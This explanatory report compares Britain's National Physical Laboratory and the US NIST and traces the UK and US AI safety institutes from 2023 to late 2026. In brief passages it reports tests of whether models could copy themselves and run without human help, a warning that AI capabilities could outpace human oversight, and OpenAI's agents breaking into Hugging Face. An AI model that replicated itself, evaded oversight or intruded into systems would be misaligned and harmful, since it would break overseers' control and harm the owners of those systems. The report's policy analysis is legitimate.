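# The UK's National Physical Laboratory and the US's NIST in national AI safety arrangements

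## Two measurement laboratories and their AI work before 2023

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) in Teddington, south-west London, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Gaithersburg, Maryland, are the national measurement laboratories of the United Kingdom and the United States. Both also work on testing artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2023 each government announced an AI safety institute, a public body to examine the most capable AI models for dangers. The US placed its institute within NIST, while the UK placed its own within a ministry. NPL continued to work on technical standards and AI assurance. Assurance means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems so that buyers, users and regulators can rely on claims about them.

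NPL is only a partial British counterpart to NIST. The two correspond closely as measurement laboratories, but NIST also has several jobs that in Britain belong to other organisations, and by early 2023 Congress had instructed it to deal with AI risk.

### What a national metrology institute does

Metrology is the science of measurement, including how to state a result's uncertainty, which is how far the true value may plausibly lie from the measured one. A national metrology institute is the laboratory that maintains a country's measurement standards, the references against which the country's other instruments are ultimately calibrated. NPL has done this for Britain since 1900, and its *National Metrology Institute* lists medicine doses, climate data and the data behind financial trading among the things that depend on this work.

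A customer who buys 500 grams of cheese cannot check the weight, but a trading standards officer from the local council can put a test weight on the grocer's scales and read the display. The accuracy of that test weight depends on its last calibration, a comparison with a more accurate weight. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, a government office, has a statutory duty to provide these calibrations to trading standards officers, according to the government's guide *UK National Measurement System* (updated June 2023). The office's own reference weights trace back to the national standard of mass at NPL. Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of nature, instead of by a metal cylinder near Paris. Every comparison adds a little uncertainty, and the laboratory that makes it estimates how much. Metrologists call a measurement traceable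 when an unbroken chain of such comparisons connects it to the standard.

Errors matter more in a hospital, where NPL audits stereotactic radiosurgery, a treatment that aims many narrow beams of radiation at a small tumour. The audit measures what dose each hospital's machine actually delivers and where, and twenty National Health Service hospitals have completed it, according to NPL's annual report (NPL, 2026). NPL supplies measurements that the hospitals and others can trust but does not regulate the hospitals, and both laboratories have approached AI in much the same way.

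### Who does what in each country

NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce, and NIST's *Our Leadership Team* describes it as non-regulatory. It has a wide remit. The services listed in its website menu, for example on NIST's *Super intelligence* (a 2017 page with a more recent title), include calibration, official time, laboratory accreditation, a national database of software vulnerabilities and a computer security centre. In Britain, several bodies perform these functions.

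| Function | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement science | NIST | NPL, with several specialised laboratories |
| Documentary standards | NIST coordinates federal agencies and drafts some text; private bodies publish | British Standards Institution (BSI), with technical help from NPL |
| Cybersecurity guidance | NIST | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Accreditation of laboratories | NIST's own programme, alongside private accreditors | UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) |
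| Ownership | Agency of the Department of Commerce | NPL: company wholly owned by the science ministry, as of June 2026 |
| Staff | About 3,470 in May 2025 | NPL: about 1,450 in 2025 |
| Money | $1,847.1 million for fiscal 2026, of which $843.9 million for laboratory programmes | NPL: revenue of £200.8 million in 2025 |

Even measurement is spread across more bodies in Britain than in the US. The UK government's guide lists separate laboratories for chemical measurement, engineering and gears, and gives responsibility for weights and measures to the Office for Product Safety and Standards. NIST, by contrast, has its own Office of Weights and Measures.

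A documentary standard is a published, agreed specification or procedure, such as a method for testing a helmet, unlike a physical reference such as the kilogram. BSI is the UK's national standards body, as Robotics and Innovation's *New UK platform aims to shape global AI standards* notes, and represents the country in the international organisations that write these documents. Its nearest American counterpart is the private American National Standards Institute (ANSI), so NIST only partly combines the roles of NPL and BSI. NIST coordinates the government's side of standards work and has lately been writing first drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) describes how NIST gathers views on a topic, turns them into a preliminary text, takes further comments and then plans to hand the result to a standards organisation, which decides what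 to do with it.

Accreditation is an independent check that a laboratory is competent to carry out the tests it sells. NIST accredits laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. In Britain, the sole national accreditation body, UKAS, assesses laboratories including NPL. In 2025 NPL completed a four-year cycle of these assessments with no major failings, against the international standards for calibration laboratories, producers of reference materials and organisers of proficiency tests.

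The two laboratories differ most in cybersecurity. NIST has published guidance on it for decades, and federal agencies must by law follow some of its security standards. In the October NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) advises organisations on how to feed the technology risks they record at lower levels into senior managers' risk decisions. In Britain, general guidance comes from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, rather than from NPL. NPL's security work includes operating the UK Telecoms Lab, where network operators and equipment makers can test the security and resilience of new equipment before it goes into British networks.

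USAFacts, which compiles US government statistics, counted 3,894 NIST employees in September 2024, and NIST told its advisers the following year that departures had cut the number by about 420 as of May 2025. The staff figure for NPL is its revenue divided by the revenue per full-time employee in its accounts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a total for fiscal 2026 that includes about $663 million Congress directed to particular projects, most of them outside NIST. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes is the fairer comparison, and it was slightly lower than the year before. NPL's funding comes mainly from long-term government contracts and competitive grants. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) still owned all of NPL's shares when the directors signed the accounts in June 2026, a month before the government broke up the department.

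### How NIST came to write a framework for AI risk

NIST staff began evaluating speech recognition in the late 1980s, search systems in 1992 and commercial face recognition in 2000. Their method changed little over that time. NIST assembled test data that the participants had not seen, fixed a task and a scoring rule, and scored every system in the same way. Developers could not tune their systems to the answers, and NIST had no product of its own to favour.

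Such tests could uncover harms as well as rank products. In 2019 Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and measured how often each wrongly matched photographs of two different people. Many of the algorithms made this error 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The developers had submitted their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST had no authority to make them fix the problem, but police forces and other buyers now had figures on these error rates.

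NIST still works this way. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (July 2026) describes a new programme that grades AI models in selected areas using data exclusive to it. NIST has also begun to teach the method. A draft it released in August 2026, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) summarises, sets out four stages for organisations to build evaluations around their own needs.

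Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 as part of that year's defence bill, and it became law on 1 January 2021. The act gave NIST two years to develop, with public and private partners, a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI systems. NIST issued a formal request for information, held three large workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It released the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023.

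The first part of the document, as NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* summarises it, discusses how to think about AI risk and describes a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias under control. The second part divides the work of managing risk into four functions, each with categories and subcategories beneath it. NIST had used the same layout for its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, so many companies already knew how to read it. A hospital that is thinking of buying software to read chest X-rays would use the functions roughly as follows:

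- **Govern.** The hospital decides who answers for its AI systems, what rules they must meet and how much risk it will accept; this function applies at every stage and to all its systems.
- **Map.** It writes down what this particular software is for, which patients and staff it will affect, and what could go wrong in that setting.
- **Measure.** It tests the software, ideally on images from its own patients, and puts figures or reasoned judgements on the risks it has mapped.
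- **Manage.** It decides which risks to treat first, whether to use the software at all, and how to monitor it and withdraw it if it fails.

The framework sets no pass mark. Under it, the hospital would measure the rate of missed tumours, for example, but decide for itself what rate is tolerable. NIST intended this because the same document has to serve a bank, a car maker and a school. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring it. Almost four years later, the consultancy Data Science & Engineering Experts (2026) reported in *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide*, written for banks and insurers, that still no financial regulator had adopted the framework as a rule, but that supervisors' expectations of firms were moving in the same direction.

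Version 1.0 remains the current text in late 2026, though NIST is revising it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This may involve more than deleting a few words, since one of the categories under "govern" is about diversity and inclusion in the workforce that handles AI risk. In a March 2026 presentation to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as forthcoming. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* records a July 2024 profile on generative AI to accompany version 1.0, and an April 2026 concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure such as power and water.

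On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so NIST's general page on the subject now has that title. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now. The AI RMF still had its original name on NIST's site the day after the order.

### How NPL came to AI

NPL's connection with AI is older than NIST's. Alan Turing designed a computer at NPL after the Second World War, and in 1948 he wrote a report for the laboratory called *Intelligent Machinery*, an early account of how a machine might learn. NPL's present AI work comes instead from data science and from the old metrological question of how much confidence to place in a number.

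That question also applies to AI. Suppose a program labels 900 out of 1,000 test images correctly. Its score is 90%, but another 1,000 images of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard uncertainty from sampling alone is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000, or a little under one percentage point, so a 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%. A rival that scores 91% on a separate sample of that size has not been shown to be better. The calculation also leaves out whether the test images were labelled correctly and whether they resemble those the buyer will use, which may be larger sources of doubt. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, likewise says that prospective users need to know the conditions of a test and how far its results apply in their own setting. He sees NPL's experience with data quality, uncertainty and traceability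 as its particular contribution. The analogy with the grocer's scales is limited, however, because "safe" and "fair" have no ultimate reference standard like the kilogram. People have to agree on what to measure before a metrologist can say how well it has been measured.

Documentary standards provide that kind of agreement, and NPL gained its first prominent role in AI policy through work on standards. The government promised an AI Standards Hub in its National AI Strategy of September 2021. In January 2022 ministers chose the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to lead a pilot with BSI and NPL, as announced in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. BSI contributed its knowledge of how standards are developed and, according to NPL's *Establishment of new AI Standards Hub pilot*, NPL contributed its expertise in metrology.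 The Hub formally opened on 12 October 2022. AIhub's *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (2022) lists its government backers as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Office for AI.

According to NPL, the Hub keeps a searchable library of AI standards, published and in preparation, and related policies, brings together people who want to help write standards, trains them, and researches where standardisation should go next. This is useful, for example, to a small company that does not know which of many overlapping documents applies to its product, or how to join the committee drafting the next one.

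The Hub has no authority over anyone. It does not issue standards, which remains the work of BSI and the international bodies. It cannot certify products, demand access to models or require companies to follow a standard. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* accurately describes it as an information hub.

### Mandates at the start of 2023

In January 2023, NIST had a statutory task and had just delivered the document Congress had asked for. NPL had no equivalent. The government's June 2023 guide to the measurement system lists two sets of statutory and policy obligations: the work of the Government Chemist, who settles disputes over the analysis of food and similar products, and weights and measures. Neither concerns AI or falls to NPL. The laboratory's part in the Standards Hub came from a strategy paper, which ministers could change without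 going to Parliament. Parliament had not given any other British body a statutory task like NIST's either.

Congress had asked NIST for voluntary guidance on all kinds of AI systems, and NIST had drafted most of it before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The Act gave NIST no right to see a company's model before release, and NPL had no such right either.

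## Why the two governments chose different hosts in 2023

The UK and US governments both published their reasons for wanting a public body to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. They said little about why the UK put its body in a ministry and the US put its in a measurement laboratory, so any explanation is partly inference.

### From taskforce to institute in Britain

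The British institute grew out of a project that was at first as much about industry as about safety. In March 2023 ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, which are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large datasets, and in April they gave it an initial £100 million. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on buying AI for public services, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The taskforce was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

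Safety soon became the main priority. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that in May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to let British officials test new models before release. On 18 June ministers appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and co-author of an annual review of the field, to chair the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* lists safety research before that autumn's international summit as a key focus. To limit conflicts of interest, Hogarth agreed to measures including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models.

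The companies had promised only "early or priority access", and officials spent the summer working out what that meant. The officials first asked for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the companies would not consider handing them over. The officials dropped the request once they saw that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They also worried that companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. Under the compromise that TIME describes, the companies kept no logs of the government's tests, and the testers typed in no classified information. For example, a tester would ask about a harmless virus, because a model that can plan advanced experiments on it can also plan them on a dangerous one.

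On 7 September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. It was part of DSIT. According to its *first progress report* (2023), DSIT's most senior official was accountable for the taskforce's spending, the Treasury applied its usual spending controls, and DSIT's ministers answered to Parliament. Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. His director, Ollie Ilott, had run the prime minister's domestic private office. The advisory board included the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

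The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the safety research and testing. DSIT's policy staff kept the taskforce's two other jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. The split separated the researchers from the policy staff, but both stayed within DSIT. Hogarth remained chair. Ministers promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

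### An institute inside NIST

The American steps took only a few days. *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023), issued on 30 October 2023, gave the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to complete a list of AI safety tasks. NIST was to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework and start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, such as those useful in cyberattacks or biological weapons. It was also to draft guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and to help provide test environments.

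That part of the order does not mention an institute. The order also gave some of the most sensitive work to the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. The department was to build tools for judging whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Britain, meanwhile, was gathering both kinds of work in one team.

The institute followed on 1 November, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the Bletchley summit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), it would lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, especially in evaluating the most advanced models. Its first specific tasks, however, were closer to NIST's traditional work. It would help develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could run tests.

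A day later NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to join a consortium, which it called a core element of the institute. Any organisation could apply if it had something relevant to contribute, such as expertise, models, data, computing or other infrastructure, or space for visiting researchers. Members would sign a cooperative research agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and its partners pool resources for joint work. The consortium had more than 200 members when NIST announced its launch in February 2024. Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi, NIST's federal AI standards coordinator, as chief technology officer (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

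The British team chose its partners more narrowly. Its first partners were mostly small specialist groups, including the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. By February 2024 the team had more than 20 partners.

### The reasons the governments gave

British ministers gave their reasons in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Command Paper 960, 2023). They argued first that companies did most of the testing of advanced models themselves, to no common standard, and that nobody outside the companies could verify the results. A public body, they said, could test without commercial pressure and be accountable to the public.

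The ministers' second argument was that only governments could test whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon. A tester has to know what would help, and some of that knowledge is classified. Their third argument was that governments could not write good rules for a technology they did not understand, so the institute's findings would inform policy in Britain and abroad. The institute itself would not regulate, declare any model safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

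These arguments are good reasons to choose a public body, but they give little reason to prefer one public body over another. NPL was also publicly owned and could have sent evidence to ministers. Only the argument from secrecy favours a host close to the intelligence agencies, and its strength depends on how easily another public body could have obtained the necessary clearances and secure computers.

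Hogarth and his colleagues came closer to explaining the choice of host when they wrote about speed. They called the taskforce a "start-up inside government". Ministers had modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and wanted the chair to have enough delegated authority to decide quickly. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of frontier AI when Hogarth arrived in June 2023. The team measured its progress by its members' total years of such experience. The total passed 50 within 11 weeks and had reached 150 by the end of October, according to Hogarth (2023). The measure is crude because it counts years rather than results, but it shows how much the founders cared about recruitment.

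The taskforce also found recruitment the hardest part of its work. Pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned", it wrote in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, and the leading companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. The taskforce could offer public service, access to several companies' models, and computing power arranged with the data science team in Downing Street. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In that report, Hogarth wrote of "a startup inside the government" and hinted at the bureaucracy its staff had had to overcome.

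American officials gave reasons more directly about the host. Raimondo said the institute would build on NIST's "long history of developing standards". In its call for consortium members, NIST pointed to its record of working with companies and public bodies, and said the institute would support use of the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST expected to rely heavily on industry to carry out the president's order. At a workshop on 17 November, NIST (2023) presented the consortium as a way to build "a new measurement science for trustworthy AI".

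NIST's lack of regulatory power probably helped as well, although none of these announcements gives it as a reason. A company may lend its models and staff more readily to an agency that cannot fine it. The administration was also relying on voluntary commitments from AI companies, some of which Raimondo had helped to secure that July. But NIST's lack of regulatory power cannot explain why the two countries chose differently, because the British institute was not a regulator either.

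A better explanation is that NIST already had a mandate from Congress, a framework that companies knew and decades of experience testing other people's algorithms, while no British body had a comparable mandate. By using NIST, the administration also avoided having to ask Congress for a new agency, and NIST could start the institute with money from its existing budget. This too is an inference, but it fits how quickly the American announcement followed the order.

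### Whether NPL could have been the host

No public evidence shows that British ministers considered NPL. Neither the command paper nor the taskforce's first progress report mentions the laboratory. Brief searches of Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates) and select committee evidence found no sign that anyone proposed it. The government instead named the Alan Turing Institute as a national institute it wanted to work closely with. Ministers do not usually publish the advice they receive, so officials may have raised NPL privately.

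UK ministers most likely chose where to house the taskforce before they had decided what it would do. In April 2023 they wanted it to buy AI for public services and build up national capability, and a measurement laboratory would have been an odd place for that work. By November the team had researchers, access to models and direct contact with the prime minister, all within DSIT. In the institute's third progress report, Hogarth (2024) wrote that Sunak and the technology secretary had decided "to double down on the bet they had made" and put the taskforce on a longer-term footing. He described a decision to keep an existing team and did not suggest that other hosts had competed for it.

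Still, NPL would have had advantages as a host. It offers policy makers specialist advice under the heading *Independent and impartial information*, and its staff do not work directly for ministers. That separation could have mattered, because the government was testing the products of companies whose investment it also wanted. But DSIT owned all of NPL's shares, so the laboratory would have been less independent than that heading suggests.

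Measurement expertise is a stronger argument. The command paper lists among the safety institute's research projects improving the science of evaluations and working out what claims a given test can support, a question metrologists ask of every instrument. Duncan argues in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* that metrology offers a transparent and well-defined way to check that AI systems perform as intended. Duncan works at NPL, but the safety institute's own chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that the science of evaluations was too weak to rule out all risks.

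NPL could also have offered continuity. It had existed since 1900, while the taskforce depended heavily on one prime minister, Rishi Sunak. He lost the general election in July 2024, but the institute survived the change of government.

NPL had little to do with frontier models, which is an argument against choosing it as host. According to NPL, national metrology institutes had used data science for years, but mainly to support physical measurement, for instance by estimating uncertainty and comparing results between laboratories. The argument is weaker than it looks, because DSIT had only one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, so either host would have had to hire almost the whole team.

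NPL's distance from power is a more plausible explanation. Its government relations staff invited officials to Teddington and hosted more than 40 visits in 2022, whereas Hogarth reported to the prime minister and had the head of GCHQ on his board. Sunak had personally obtained the companies' promises of access, which the director of a measurement laboratory probably could not have done in one meeting.

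The American institute shows that a measurement laboratory can get such access, though more slowly. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that October the White House told it to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations, according to TIME. The British institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. NPL might have taken longer than NIST, because most leading developers are American and the British government has little legal authority over them.

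There is no good evidence that NPL would have faced tighter hiring limits than DSIT, where the taskforce was subject to ordinary Treasury controls. The taskforce's advantage in recruitment came more from the prime minister's backing and the promise of model access than from its legal form, and ministers could have given NPL some of that backing. But they could not easily have built a new division there in the five months between Hogarth's appointment and the summit.

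### Early doubts about NIST's capacity

NIST was a suitable host, but it did not have money to spare. In February 2023, months before the institute existed, Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023) reported on a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The study found that 63% of the research buildings on NIST's two main campuses fell short of the Commerce Department's standards for building condition. Power was unreliable, and leaks had damaged equipment. *Decaying Facilities Threaten NIST’s Physics Labs, Panel Finds* (Taylor, 2024) reported that another expert panel warned in January 2024 that the physics laboratories in Boulder, Colorado, needed hundreds of millions of dollars of repairs.

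A leaking roof does less harm to a team testing language models over the internet than to one running atomic clocks. But the repairs competed with AI work for NIST's funding, which Congress was cutting. In a June 2024 budget update, Szakal put that funding at $1,460 million for the fiscal year, down about 10% from $1,627 million the year before.

| NIST funding | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
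| Research programmes | $890 million | $857 million |
| Facilities, excluding projects for outside bodies | $130 million | $88 million |
| US AI Safety Institute | None | Up to $10 million, from the research budget |

The institute's money therefore came out of a shrinking research budget. TIME put the British institute's funding at around ten times that of its American counterpart. The gap was wide, though the comparison is rough because the £100 million was start-up funding for the taskforce and the $10 million was a one-year maximum.

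The cuts also affected staff. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House science committee in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring and let go of students and postdoctoral researchers. The freeze put NIST at a disadvantage in competing with AI companies for researchers. Axios (2024) reported that NIST had asked for an extra $47.5 million for AI research in the following year, while Republicans on the House spending committee were aiming for a 6% cut.

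NIST's supporters shared the worry. More than 80 companies, universities and campaign groups signed a letter that April asking Congress to meet NIST's request, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which helped organise it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) that lawmakers widely saw NIST as uniquely qualified to lead on AI, but that it could not carry out its new duties without the money. Both groups were lobbying for NIST, but their concern matched Locascio's. She had told Congress that NIST was on track to meet the deadlines in the president's order, but that the work ahead would be "very, very tough" without more funding. NIST published its guidance on generative AI that July, as the order required.

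## What happened to the two institutes in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and shifted their focus towards national security. In 2026 both institutes moved closer to the head of government. The British one did so through a published reorganisation and the American one, according to press reports, through an informal request. Over the two years the British institute gained money and influence, while the American centre lost two directors and reportedly stopped publishing its reports on AI models.

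### Britain: a new name, then a new department

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Other parts of DSIT would handle bias and the government's work on AI assurance.

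Kyle said in his statement to Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That is fair for its work on weapons, but Kyle also added work. He set up a criminal misuse team to operate jointly with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. He named the defence ministry's science laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research as partners, but did not mention NPL among them.

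Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT in his first week. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, with its own prime ministerial adviser, to drive the overall strategy.

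The rest of AI policy was split between departments. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the culture department took over the government's AI incubator, while the business department took AI adoption and emerging technologies. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting any work done before September or October. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT.

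The institute's new position proved useful that same month. On 29 November its two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to warn him about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). He read two passages aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and published the letter that afternoon. The transcript is in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* by Liam Byrne (2026), one of the MPs who questioned him. The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without any human involvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could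 outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the harm could be significant.

Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports the institute's earlier finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the institute put the doubling time at under five months, and it judged that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five.

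Burnham responded with a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles for an international agreement. One principle is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the institute will also publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

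### The United States: new duties and two lost directors

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed at NIST, and Lutnick made it the government's main point of contact for AI companies on testing and joint research. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current duties. They overlap with the British institute's on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, but include several that Kyle did not give his institute. The centre assesses rival countries' AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to work with NIST staff towards US dominance of international standards.

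The centre kept and widened its access to unreleased models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier agreements, presumably those of 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit Lutnick's directions and the White House's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The centre's listed duties cover unclassified evaluations, but the new agreements also support testing in classified settings.

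Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the centre gained a director, who was fired within days. His successor, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July after three months. A department official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

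CAISI then changed its name again, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) under Trump's order of 29 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the term.

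### Reports of White House control and halted publication

The most serious doubts about the centre's independence come from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News on 8 November. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly stopped. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

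Sixteen days later the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. Measuring uplift is important for assessing weapons risks because a model that recites textbook facts may add little to what a would-be attacker could already do, while one that corrects a failed experiment may add a great deal.

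The draft shows that the centre still publishes some work, but it covers methods rather than the results Congress was asking about. A company or a foreign government can learn from it how to run an uplift study, but not what the centre found when it tested a given model. The latest model assessment on the centre's website covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

The reports on models had stopped by August, whereas in November AP described the request to report to the White House as recent. The halt therefore probably came first, and the new reporting line cannot be its whole cause, although the White House may have had influence before then. A small team without a permanent director may also have finished fewer reports, or more of its work may have become classified.

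### The dispute over British access to American models

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The reasoning is presumably that a model good at finding software flaws is safer to share once defenders have had time to fix flaws in their own software. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy was either recent or loosely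 applied, because the British institute had been testing unreleased models since early 2024.

Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It announced that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about this in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

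On 11 October, 17 days after the first newspaper report of the restriction, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The restriction had lasted somewhat longer than 17 days, since Anthropic had withheld its model before the first report. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, describes the reversal as a softer line on international safety work, though neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had commented.

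Britain had no legal power to counter the request. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Goodwill was not enough in this case because another government also had a say. A British law requiring tests before release would strengthen the institute's position with companies that want to sell in Britain, but it could not stop Washington from telling those companies to wait. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might release its model later in Britain.

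MPs were already asking about the voluntary system because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient or was considering new legal requirements.

### How the two bodies compare

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
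| Host | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | NIST, part of the Department of Commerce |
| Money | Roughly $80 million a year, on AP's ratio | $10 million a year |
| Leadership | Two directors | NIST's director, acting since July 2026 |
| Publication | Model evaluations and research | Methods; reports on models had stopped by August 2026 |
| Power to demand models | None | None |
| Standards work | Asked in November 2026 to publish details of international standards | A standing duty, shared with NIST staff |

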